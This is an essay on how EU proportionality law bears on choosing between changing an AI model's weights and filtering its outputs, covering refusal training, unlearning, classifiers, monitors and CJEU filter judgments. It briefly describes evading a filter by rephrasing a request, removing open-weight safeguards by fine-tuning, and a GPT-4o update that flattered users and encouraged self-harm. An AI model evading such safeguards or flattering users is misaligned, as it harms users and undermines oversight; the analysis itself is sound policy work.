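# Proportionality tests and the choice between changing an AI model and filtering what it produces

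## Safeguards inside a model and safeguards around it

A company that wants to stop its AI product from producing something harmful, such as a nude picture of a real person or the full text of a novel still in copyright, can change the model so that it is less able or less likely to produce the material. Or it can leave the model as it is and put filters, instructions and monitoring around it. Most large developers do some of both. The choice matters in law because the two options differ in cost and permanence, and because the EU law test of proportionality limits the burdens a public authority may impose when a lighter one would do.

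Model-level safeguards change a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does. Wrapper-level safeguards sit around an unchanged model. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, draws a related line between a model and a system, and a filter belongs to the system. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) gives GPT-3.5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, the product OpenAI built on it, as an example of a system.

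### Weights and training

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. A sentence or picture enters the first layer as a string of numbers, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces the output. The developer feeds the network examples instead of choosing the weights by hand. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

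The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning comes next and takes much less computation. The developer either continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or has people rate the model's answers and adjusts the weights so that it produces more answers like those they rated well.

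What a model learns is spread across its weights. A fact or concept often has no identifiable place in them, as Marino and colleagues point out, so a developer cannot simply delete it.

### One request through a hosted service

In a hosted service, the model runs on the company's computers, and users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface but never hold the weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards for one such model, an image generator. A user might, for example, upload a photograph of an acquaintance and ask for a version without clothes.

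OpenAI applied the first safeguard before training. It filtered the training data to reduce personal information, and it used classifiers to exclude or reduce explicit material. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that labels a text or an image as allowed or not. This filtering is a model-level safeguard because the model's weights never adjust to the removed examples. An image generator trained on few nude pictures should be worse at making them.

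A service will usually add a system prompt to each request. The developer or a firm building on the model can write this prompt, which gives standing instructions in ordinary language about what the product is for and what it should decline. A system prompt is wrapper-level because editing it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's image service also uses special safety prompts at this point, along with two wrapper-level checks. First, a language model checks the request against company policy before anything reaches the image generator. Then a safety model that OpenAI calls a monitor examines the user's words and the uploaded photograph, and blocks generation if either breaks the rules.

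The main model runs only after that, and three more model-level safeguards may have shaped its behaviour. One is refusal training, which is fine-tuning that makes a model decline certain requests. Developers also collect known tricks for getting round refusals and train the model on those. The other two safeguards deal with material that the model has already learned. Retraining means starting again from cleaned data, while unlearning means altering the finished model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the material.

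There is a formal definition of unlearning, which Marino and colleagues set out. Let *D* be the full training data, *D_f* the part to forget and *D_r* the rest. Retraining applies the training procedure *A* to *D_r* alone. An unlearning algorithm *U* begins instead with the finished model and edits it. Training involves chance, so each route leads to a range of possible models with different probabilities, and the definition compares the two ranges. For any set *B* of possible results:

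P(unlearning gives a result in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a result in *B*) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact, and no statistical test could distinguish its results from those of retraining. Otherwise, it is approximate. Nobody can compute this closeness directly for large models, so researchers use proxies, such as attacks that try to infer whether a given item was in the training data.

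In the image service, the monitor also checks the finished picture, and a picture that breaks the policy never reaches the user. This output check is wrapper-level too. Chat services are more complicated because text appears piece by piece. A help page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes requests blocked before Claude responds from requests blocked midstream, and the company bills the two differently.

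Monitoring and usage limits are wrapper-level safeguards. After the model answers, the operator can log requests, look for patterns across many of them and close accounts. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse of its image service, and suspends some accounts where it detects a continuing pattern. Usage limits (who may have an account, how many requests it may send, which functions it may use) can apply before the system accepts a request. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to open its Astra model's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first.

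A developer can change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself, as Anthropic did with two products it launched in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Mythos was released without the cybersecurity safeguards to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company repeated the arrangement in September with version 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the two products "configurations" of one model.

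### Borderline cases

Refusal training changes the weights, so it counts as a model-level safeguard, but it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from a 2023 paper by Jain and co-authors, who argue that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's capabilities and typically adds only a thin layer, which they call a "wrapper". This wrapper is inside the weights, unlike a filter that an operator can switch off. If a legal rule concerns a model's outputs, refusal training and filtering are alternative ways to comply. If it concerns what the weights contain, refusal training may do no more than a filter to satisfy it.

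An outsider may also struggle to tell the two kinds of safeguard apart. According to a developer guide from Anthropic, a block by a classifier is distinct from a refusal by the model, but the programming interface reports both as a "refusal". The developer has to check another field to learn which classifier made the block.

Filters cause the opposite confusion, because many of them are trained models. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the biology filter on Fable 5, which had been catching many ordinary health questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, developed new training data from them and retrained the classifier. This training changed the classifier's weights but not Fable's, so the measure was wrapper-level. Other filters don't rely on a trained classifier. OpenAI uses hash matching, which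 compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a list, to catch known child abuse images. It adds a trained classifier for images that are not yet on any list.

A useful way to tell a model-level safeguard from a wrapper-level one is to check whether it changes the model's own weights. A classifier that sorts training data helps to produce a model-level safeguard, but the same classifier is a wrapper-level safeguard when it screens users' requests. Activation classifiers, which OpenAI has added to its defences against cyber misuse, are also wrapper-level. They read the internal numbers that a model computes while it handles a request, but they leave its weights unchanged.

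The word "unlearning" can mislead lawyers because it is used in two senses. Marino and colleagues confine it to methods that change a model's parameters, which is the better usage. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) reports that, for generative AI, the term now also covers suppressing outputs. A company that promises to make its model "unlearn" a book could therefore mean that it will install a filter. The same paper warns against treating the two as equivalent. Suppressing an output leaves the information in the weights, and removing information from the weights guarantees nothing about outputs, because models generalise beyond the exact content of their training data.

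### Who can act, how fast and at what cost

The developer of a hosted model can use every safeguard described so far, but a firm that builds its own product on that model is mostly limited to safeguards around it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that operate while a model is in use, shows how providers and their customers divide the work. Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, gives customers adjustable filters for four categories of harm. OpenAI supplies a framework for checking inputs, outputs and the tools an AI agent uses, but the customer has to write the rules. Firms can also add OpenAI's free classifier, described in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). More than one company's filters can apply to the same model. For example, Vertex AI screens images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's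 own filters.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives a firm limited control over its weights. The firm still cannot clean the original training data or repeat the pre-training. Ordinary users can influence the model only through what they type.

The wrapper is usually faster to change than the model. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and Anthropic's overhaul of its biology classifier took several weeks. Data cleaning is slower. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may discover that the cleaning went wrong only when a long training run ends, and may then have to retrain from scratch. Changes to a hosted model can sometimes be quick, though. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering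 and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version, which it could do because it still had the old weights.

The burdens are harder to compare, since they fall at different times and on different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an order to retrain could be extremely expensive. Cleaning the data before training can be much less expensive. Casper and colleagues cite a method that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training that followed, although it also discarded many harmless documents. A filter costs little to install but uses computing power for as long as the service runs. Its mistakes also affect users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists, because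 the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Monitoring reduces privacy. For Fable, Mythos and later models of similar capability, Anthropic requires that all traffic, including that of business customers, be open to safety review for 30 days.

The two kinds of safeguard differ most when a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer can publish a filter alongside it, but users can leave the filter out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore sets a higher standard for safeguards in the weights, which must survive fine-tuning by someone trying to remove them. Refusal training is vulnerable to this attack. Cleaning the training data leaves less to uncover, but a determined user can train the missing material back in. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can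 undo any model's safeguards, so developers are left trying to make removal as laborious as possible.

A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but private ones remain. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, its developer would face much the same problem, since the thief would have the weights without the filters.

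With open weights, then, a regulator who wants a lasting safeguard has few options outside the model. The choice is harder for hosted services. Suppose an image service has filters that stop most of the nude pictures its users try to make, but the model can still produce all of them. Changing the model might cost far more than filtering and impair some harmless uses. Leaving it unchanged means relying on the filters for as long as the service runs. If the filters stop most of the harm, may the law still require the developer to change the model?

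## The proportionality test and whom it binds

EU courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a public authority has burdened people more than its purpose justifies. A law ordering the image service's developer to retrain its model would have to pass the test, as would a law ordering it to scan every user's requests. No EU court appears to have applied the whole test to a choice between changing a model and filtering its output. The principles come chiefly from judgments about hormones in livestock, antibiotics in animal feed and records of phone calls.

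### The stages of the test

The usual starting point is a 1990 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others*, which lawyers call *Fedesa*. In 1988 the Council of member states' ministers banned five hormones from livestock farming. Drug manufacturers and their trade federation challenged the British rules implementing the ban, and an English court asked the Court of Justice whether the ban was valid. The Court held that a ban on an economic activity must be "appropriate and necessary in order to achieve the objectives legitimately pursued". Where several appropriate measures are available, the authority must choose the least burdensome, and even that measure must not do harm out of proportion to its aims.

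Lawyers divide this formula into four stages. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Finally, the court balances the burden against the benefit, a stage also called proportionality in the strict sense. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union binds the EU itself to the principle, so EU action may not go beyond what the Treaties' objectives require.

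The manufacturers lost at every stage. They argued that the ban was unenforceable and would create a dangerous black market. The Court answered that inspectors had other methods besides testing animals and meat. It also doubted that allowing only the natural hormones would have prevented a black market in cheaper and more dangerous ones. The Council said, and the manufacturers did not dispute, that any partial authorisation would have needed costly controls that might not have worked.

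A developer who defends a filter is proposing something similar to partial authorisation, leaving the capability in place and policing its use. *Fedesa* suggests that a legislature may treat the cost and unreliability of policing as reasons to remove the thing being policed, though it doesn't settle the developer's case.

The Court dealt with the manufacturers' financial losses in one sentence, holding that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders. The formula applies to costs as well as bans. In a 1990 judgment on a cereals levy, available on the legal database BAILII, the Court used nearly the same words for measures that impose financial burdens on businesses. An order to retrain a model would be such a burden.

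### What necessity compares

Necessity is the stage at which a filter competes directly with a change to the model, so its terms need to be exact. Let *E(X)* stand for how well a measure *X* achieves the aim, and *R(X)* for how heavily it restricts people's rights and interests. Measure *A* fails only if there is some available measure *B* for which

E(B) ≥ E(A) and R(B) < R(A)

Feshti and Golemi explain that the question of necessity comes up between measures that are equally suitable but limit people's interests to different degrees. A milder measure that works less well therefore does not make a stricter one unnecessary.

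Suppose, for example, that users of the image service try 10,000 times a month to undress a real person. Twenty attempts would succeed with a retrained model, and 200 would succeed with the old model behind a filter. The filter is far cheaper, but an order to retrain still passes the necessity stage, because the filter lets through 180 more pictures. The developer can argue that avoiding those pictures isn't worth the cost of retraining, but that argument belongs to the balancing stage. Now suppose that a better filter also let only 20 attempts through and restricted people less than retraining did. The order would fail as unnecessary, and the court would not reach the balancing stage.

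A developer could propose a package of filters, monitoring and usage limits as *B*, and the authority would then have to compare its order with the whole package. The authority should scrutinize *A* just as closely, since a retrained model may also produce some of the forbidden material.

The comparison also depends on how the authority defines its aim. In *Fedesa*, the manufacturers pointed to giving consumers information and advice as a milder alternative. That might have been enough if the only aim had been to calm unfounded worries. But the Council also wanted to protect health and remove trade barriers, and the Court accepted that labels and information could not achieve those aims. Similarly, filtering an AI model's output is an alternative to changing its weights if the aim is to keep a novel's text from reaching users, but even a perfect filter does not help if the aim is to keep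 the text out of the weights.

An authority could try to win every case by defining the aim as the measure it already prefers. Courts can partly guard against this by looking behind the stated aim, as the Court of Justice did in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The case concerned a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The directive's declared purpose was to harmonise national rules, but the Court found that its "material objective" was to fight serious crime and tested the directive against that aim.

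### The rights on each side

The restrictions that the formula represents as a single number, *R(X)*, fall on different people, all of whom have rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A person whose photograph someone has altered to make them appear naked can rely on the rights to dignity (Article 1), private life (Article 7) and the protection of personal data (Article 8). Children have additional rights under Article 24. Authors and publishers have a right to intellectual property under Article 17(2). These rights generally support stronger safeguards.

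Users have freedom of expression and information under Article 11, and their own rights to private life and data protection. The developer has freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, which covers choices about how to build and run a product.

Retraining mainly burdens the developer, although users lose something too if, for example, a model trained on few nudes draws anatomy badly for an art student. Filters and monitoring mainly burden users. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court thought that storing communications records might affect how freely people expressed themselves, even though the records contained no message content. It added that people were likely to feel they were under constant surveillance because the companies kept the records without telling their customers. A log of someone's conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more than a list of phone calls.

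A filter can therefore be milder for the developer but harsher for users. The necessity formula cannot rank two measures when neither restricts everyone less, so the choice has to be made by balancing. Tridimas (2023) lists factors the Court considers when rights conflict, including the importance of the right in the EU's hierarchy of norms, how far legislation has elaborated it, how serious and extensive the restriction is, and whether the restriction comes from EU or national law.

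Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a public authority may limit any of these rights only if the limit passes the proportionality test and meets two other conditions. The limit must have a basis in law, so a regulator could not order retraining merely because it thought retraining was wise. The limit must also respect the essence of the right, a core that no aim can justify taking away.

The Court found that the records directive did not compromise the essence of the right to privacy, because it gave nobody access to the content of communications. A year later, in *Schrems*, the Court held that laws giving public authorities generalised access to content do compromise it. A law that made AI developers hand all their users' conversations to the police would probably fail for that reason, however many crimes it prevented. A filter that checks a request and stores nothing is far less intrusive.

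### How closely the Court looks

The Court uses the same formula in most cases but applies it much more strictly in some than in others. In *Fedesa* it gave the Council wide discretion, because the Treaty made the Council politically responsible for agricultural policy. The ban would be unlawful only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The Court used the same standard in *Germany v Council*, a 1994 case about banana imports. According to the Max-EuP encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality*, critics have complained since the 1990s that this approach neglects the balancing stage and leaves individual rights poorly protected. *Fedesa* gives them some support, since the Court addressed the manufacturers' losses in a single sentence.

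The Court was much stricter in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It held that the legislature may have less discretion when a measure interferes with fundamental rights, depending on the area concerned, the nature of the right, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. The records directive affected almost everyone in Europe and interfered seriously with their privacy, so the Court reviewed it strictly. It held that limits on the protection of personal data may apply "only in so far as is strictly necessary". *The Court of Justice and the Data Retention Directive*, an article on the judgment, describes this as a strict scrutiny test for EU laws that seriously interfere with important rights.

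The directive passed the suitability stage easily. Its opponents pointed out that it did not cover every means of communication and that some methods allowed anonymity. The Court agreed that these gaps made the directive less effective, but held that they did not make it unsuitable. By the same reasoning, a filter or a change to the model's weights may still be suitable even if some users can circumvent it.

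The directive failed the necessity test. It covered people with no link to crime, and even people whose communications were subject to professional secrecy. It set no objective limits on which officials could see the records, and it did not require a court or an independent body to review access beforehand. It also fixed the storage period regardless of how useful each kind of record was. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was of the utmost importance, but this did not make the measure necessary.

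This reasoning doesn't quite fit the formula. The Court never identified a narrower scheme that would have helped the police equally well. If companies had kept records only for one area or one group of suspects, the police would presumably have missed some criminals. The Court faulted the directive because nothing limited its scope. Under strict review, then, the Court seems to do some of the balancing at the necessity stage, so a harsh measure can fail even if the alternatives are somewhat less effective. A defender of filters could use that point, but only where the order to change the model seriously interfered with a fundamental right.

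An order to retrain a model mainly restricts the developer's freedom to conduct a business, which the Court held in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that public authorities may limit in many ways. A legal duty to monitor users interferes with their privacy, and courts review such interference strictly. So the measure that is cheaper for the developer could face the harder test in court. This is an inference from cases about phone records and television rights, and it has limits. A filter that stores nothing interferes with privacy much less than the records directive did, and an order to remove a large amount of lawful material from a model would affect users' freedom of expression.

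### Proof and scientific uncertainty

The strictness of review also affects who has to prove what. The manufacturers in *Fedesa* claimed to have scientific evidence that the five hormones were safe. The Court declined to investigate. National authorities disagreed about the dangers, and this disagreement was enough to bring the ban within the Council's discretion. Under this lenient standard, a challenger has to show that the legislature made a manifest error, and evidence that reasonable experts disagree does not prove one.

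An authority that seriously restricts a fundamental right must justify the restriction. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the text of the directive lacked the necessary limits.

The Court developed proportionality to restrain the EU's own institutions (Rosanò, 2015, *The Need for Proportionality*) and then applied it to national laws that interfere with obligations under EU law. A member state that restricts trade also bears the burden of proving that the restriction is necessary. However, in *Commission v Italy* (2009), a case about motorcycle trailers, the Court held that a state need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well.

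A similar rule would be sensible for AI. A regulator that ordered retraining would have to address the serious alternatives but not rule out every filter someone might invent. The developer would need to supply much of the evidence, since it has the logs and test results that show how well its filters work.

When nobody has good evidence yet, EU law allows a public authority to act under the precautionary principle. The leading case is *Pfizer*, which the Court of First Instance (now the General Court, the EU's second-highest court) decided in 2002. The Council had banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans, so that doctors could no longer rely on the drugs. Pfizer, the only company in the world that made one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul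 the ban.

The science was unsettled. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined evidence from Denmark and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health there. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing new. The Council banned virginiamycin anyway, and the court upheld the ban.

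Under the judgment, an authority may act before it has proved that a risk is real or how serious it is, and before any harm occurs. But it may not act on what the court called "mere conjecture". According to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), it also may not insist on zero risk. Before acting, it must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows.

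Politicians may depart from their experts' advice because they, unlike the experts, answer to the public for the level of risk that society accepts. But Segnana reports that they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion they reject.

The court went a little further in a companion case involving Alpharma, which made another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc. No scientific committee had assessed that product specifically before the ban, but the court let the Council rely on what scientists knew about related antibiotics. It also let the Council exclude, as a class, products that doctors used to treat people.

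*Pfizer* would help a regulator that doubted that a developer's filters would hold. Published circumventions of similar filters would be evidence of a risk even if nobody had yet broken this particular filter, but mere speculation that someone might break it one day would not. The court also gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible, and publishing a model's weights is just as hard to undo.

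The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. *Pfizer* concerned human health, and a publisher who feared losing book sales could not simply borrow its reasoning. The Council also described its ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. A regulator can lift a temporary restriction on an AI service if its fears turn out to be wrong, but it cannot return the time and money a developer has already spent on retraining.

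### How the test reaches a private developer

An obvious objection to using this test for AI companies is that it binds public bodies. Article 5(4) of the Treaty concerns action by the EU. Under Article 51(1), the Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Since 2018 the Court has allowed private parties to enforce a few Charter rights directly against each other, such as the right to paid annual leave, but it has not required companies in general to justify their product decisions.

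The objection is right that a developer owes nobody a proportionality analysis if it decides by itself to filter a model instead of retraining it. When Anthropic keeps traffic open to safety review for 30 days, it is applying its own policy, which must comply with data protection law and its contracts. But if a statute required Anthropic to do this, the statute would have to satisfy Article 52(1).

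The test therefore affects a developer when a public authority is behind the demand, most clearly when a legislature imposes the duty. *Digital Rights Ireland* concerned duties on private phone and internet companies to keep records, and those EU-level duties ended when the Court declared the directive invalid. The case was brought by a campaign group in Ireland, which relied on owning a mobile phone, and by more than 11,000 applicants in Austria, rather than by the companies. Users could likewise challenge a law that forced AI developers to monitor them, even if the developers were content to comply.

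Proportionality can also apply through a court order. When a victim or a publisher sues a developer, both parties are private, but the judge is a public authority and has to respect the rights of both. For intellectual property, a 2004 EU directive on enforcement requires remedies to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Court of Justice's judgments on internet filters deal largely with orders of this type. Proportionality often matters more to the remedy than to liability. A court might find that a model infringes copyright because of what its weights contain, and still have to choose between an order to filter the outputs and an order to change or destroy the model.

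Regulators can also issue orders. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a national authority can order a company to make its data processing comply with the rules. According to the law's preamble, each such measure should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The European Commission has corrective powers over the largest AI models.

A regulator should also hold itself to a stricter standard than a court would. An ECB speech on monetary policy cites the Court's president, Koen Lenaerts, for the point that a policymaking body's proportionality assessment differs in scope from a court's review of the result. If a court would intervene only over a manifest error, a regulator could order needless retraining and win the case, even though it had a duty to look for the less restrictive measure.

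Some statutes require a private company, such as a developer, to make the comparison itself, and a regulator or a court can check the result. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required companies to take "appropriate" security measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risk, and a 2002 directive set a similar standard for communications services. The Court of Justice quoted both provisions in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The GDPR has kept this approach, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they create.

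The effect of a proportionality test depends on whom it binds. When an authority orders retraining, the test limits what the authority can order but does not oblige anyone to change a model. When a developer has a duty to take appropriate measures, the test sets a minimum for what the developer must do. A filter alone may not meet that minimum if changing the model's weights would prevent much more harm at reasonable cost.

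The developer may count its own costs where the statute allows it, but the Court has been wary of this. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it objected that the directive let phone and internet companies consider expense when deciding how securely to store the records, because it wanted a particularly high level of protection for so much sensitive data. That objection does not apply directly to a developer, because the directive forced the companies to keep the records, whereas a developer chooses to train its model. If anything, though, a company that creates a risk voluntarily has a weaker claim to save money on controlling it.

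The burden of proof can also change. An authority that orders retraining has to defend its order, but under the GDPR's duty to take appropriate measures, the company responsible for the data must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A developer in that position needs its own test results for its filters and cannot simply wait for the regulator to prove that they leak.

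## What the Court of Justice has said about filters

The Court of Justice's leading judgments on filters concern internet access companies, social networks, video platforms and a classified-advertising site, not AI models. The comparison is imperfect because these services pass on material that other people supply, while an AI developer's own system produces the material. The judgments are still the closest guide to how well a filter has to work, how much lawful material it may block and how much a court may make a company spend on it.

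### Orders to search everything

In 2004 SABAM, a Belgian society that manages authors' and composers' rights, concluded that customers of the internet provider Scarlet were sharing its music without paying, using peer-to-peer software, which passes files directly between users' computers. A Brussels court appointed an expert, who found many technical obstacles to filtering but could not entirely rule it out. In 2007 the court ordered Scarlet to make it impossible for customers to exchange SABAM's music in this way, or pay a recurring penalty. Scarlet appealed, arguing that nobody had proved that such filters worked or would go on working, and that some file-sharing programs already prevented outsiders from checking what they carried.

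Before looking into whether a filter would work, the Belgian appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such an order. In *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL* (2011), the Court held that it did not, and gave two reasons.

One was Article 15(1) of the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, which forbids member states to impose a general duty on companies to monitor the information they transmit or store for others. Scarlet would have had to find the peer-to-peer traffic among all its customers' communications, pick out the files containing protected works, decide which of those files were being shared unlawfully, and block them. The Court held that this meant actively watching everything every customer sent or received.

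The Court's other reason came from the Charter. Copyright is a fundamental right but not an absolute one, and the Court weighed it against Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business and its customers' rights. Scarlet would have had to install a "complicated, costly, permanent computer system" and pay for all of it, partly to protect works that nobody had yet created. The system would have collected customers' IP addresses, which can identify them. It might also have blocked lawful files, because copyright exceptions differ between member states and some authors give their work away.

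The Court repeated this reasoning less than three months later in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). Netlog ran a social network that tens of millions of people used every day, and SABAM wanted it to stop offering SABAM's music through users' profiles, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. The result was the same even though Netlog stored files, whereas Scarlet transmitted them.

Neither judgment outlawed all filters. The Court ruled on a system that searched all or nearly all of the material, applied to every user, worked preventively, ran for an unlimited time and was entirely at the company's expense. It didn't say which of these features made the system unlawful, so an order with a fixed term, or one that made rightholders pay a share of the cost, might be lawful. The Court also never asked whether a milder measure would have stopped as much copying, the comparison that the necessity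 stage normally requires. It went straight to whether there was a "fair balance" between the rights.

### Orders with a known target

A court has more freedom to order blocking when it knows what it wants blocked. The website kino.to offered films without their producers' consent, and two of the producers, Constantin Film and Wega, asked the Austrian courts to make the internet provider UPC Telekabel block it. Telekabel had no business relationship with the site. The first court told Telekabel which technical methods to use. An appeal court kept the prohibition but let the company choose the methods. Telekabel objected that users could get round every kind of block and that some were too expensive.

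The Court accepted this sort of order in *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014). The company could choose measures that suited its resources and avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable ones, so it would not have to make "unbearable sacrifices". The measures had to prevent access to the films, or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage people from trying. They did not have to block access completely, since there might be no practical way to do so. They also could not needlessly keep people from lawful information, and internet users had to be able to challenge the company's choice of measures in court.

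The Austrian judges had also asked the harder question of whether a court could impose specific measures that cost a considerable amount and that people could easily evade without technical knowledge. The Court did not answer because its reply on the other type of order had settled the dispute. The answer would matter to a developer ordered to install a particular filter that is easy to evade.

*Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) concerned a defamatory comment that a Facebook user added when sharing an article about Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. Facebook did not remove the comment when she asked, so she went to court. A Vienna court ordered the company to stop publishing her photograph alongside the same allegations or others with an equivalent meaning. Facebook disputed how far this duty extended.

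The Court held that the ban on general monitoring allows monitoring "in a specific case", such as a post that a court has examined and declared illegal. Because other users might easily copy the post, a national court may order the company to remove identical versions, whoever uploads them. It may also order the removal of equivalent versions if the content remains essentially unchanged, as *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook on the Expanding Scope of Internet Service Providers’ Monitoring* (2019) summarises the condition. The differences in wording must be small enough that the company need not assess for itself whether the new version is illegal.

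Facebook's software may have to scan as many posts to find copies of one post as Netlog's software would have scanned files. Facebook's duty counts as specific because a judge has already identified the post to look for, and the search requires little further judgment.

### Filters that legislation requires

The Court came closest to a full proportionality analysis of filtering in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable for works their users upload without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it makes best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works rightholders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul the parts of the article that led to filtering, arguing that algorithms would block lawful videos before anyone had seen them.

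The Court agreed with much of Poland's description. According to *Article 17 survives but freedom of expression safeguards are key* (2022), it accepted that platforms in effect have to review uploads in advance once rightholders have supplied the necessary information. It also saw no valid alternative to automatic recognition and filtering tools for this task, as *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) points out. It therefore treated Article 17 as a restriction on freedom of expression and tested it under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

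The Court upheld the article. On necessity, it acknowledged that relying on licences and on takedown after notice would restrict speech less, but held that it would also protect copyright less well. Under the test described earlier, a less restrictive measure must be equally effective, so Poland's challenge failed on this point, as such challenges usually do. The Court also relied on the safeguards in the article, which excludes measures that filter and block lawful content during upload, protects parody and pastiche, and gives users a way to complain. It added that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

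Every filter makes some mistakes, so the word "adequately" matters a great deal, but the Court did not set a permitted error rate. Platforms can comply most safely by automatically blocking only clear cases, such as an upload of an entire film, and having people review the rest.

In *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (2025), the Court based a much more demanding duty on data protection law. In August 2018 someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian site, publi24.ro, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, deleted the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other sites had copied it and kept it online. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement.

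The Court of Justice held that Russmedia shared the role of controller with the advertiser. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company copy, alter and pass on advertisements for its own purposes. As a controller, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it published them. Sensitive data, which the GDPR specially protects, include information about a person's sex life, and the Court held that such information qualifies even if it is false. Russmedia then had to check whether the advertiser was the person concerned. If not, it had to refuse publication unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied.

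Russmedia could not rely on the e-commerce directive to avoid these duties, because the directive does not cover data protection questions. The Court added that the duties could not count as general monitoring in any event, but Woods points out that it did not explain why. A site arguably has to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones, and this is a more open-ended search than comparing pictures with a database of known child abuse images. Woods also notes that the ban on general monitoring is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which has different wording on data protection. It isn't clear whether the Court would reach the same result under that act.

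The judgment is hard to reconcile with *Scarlet Extended* if we consider only monitoring. The most likely explanation is that the Court saw Russmedia as responsible for its own use of personal data, whereas Scarlet was helping to enforce someone else's copyright. If so, a company's role in the harm affects how much checking a court may expect from it.

### Four rules for a filter

**Effectiveness.** Under *UPC Telekabel*, a measure in a copyright case must at least make access difficult and seriously discourage people. Suppose the image service blocks the word "undress" but still carries out the instruction "remove the jacket, then the shirt". That filter would probably fail the test, because ordinary users would soon find the workaround. A filter that only a patient expert could defeat might pass.

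The standard seems to rise with the seriousness of the harm. When a company publishes sensitive data about someone, the Court expects security measures that can effectively prevent that person from losing control of the data. Even then, the GDPR requires the company to manage the risk, not to eliminate it. An unlawful copy does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate, and the company must be allowed to show that they were appropriate. Under the same approach, an AI developer could defend a filter that someone had circumvented if it had good evidence of how the filter normally performed.

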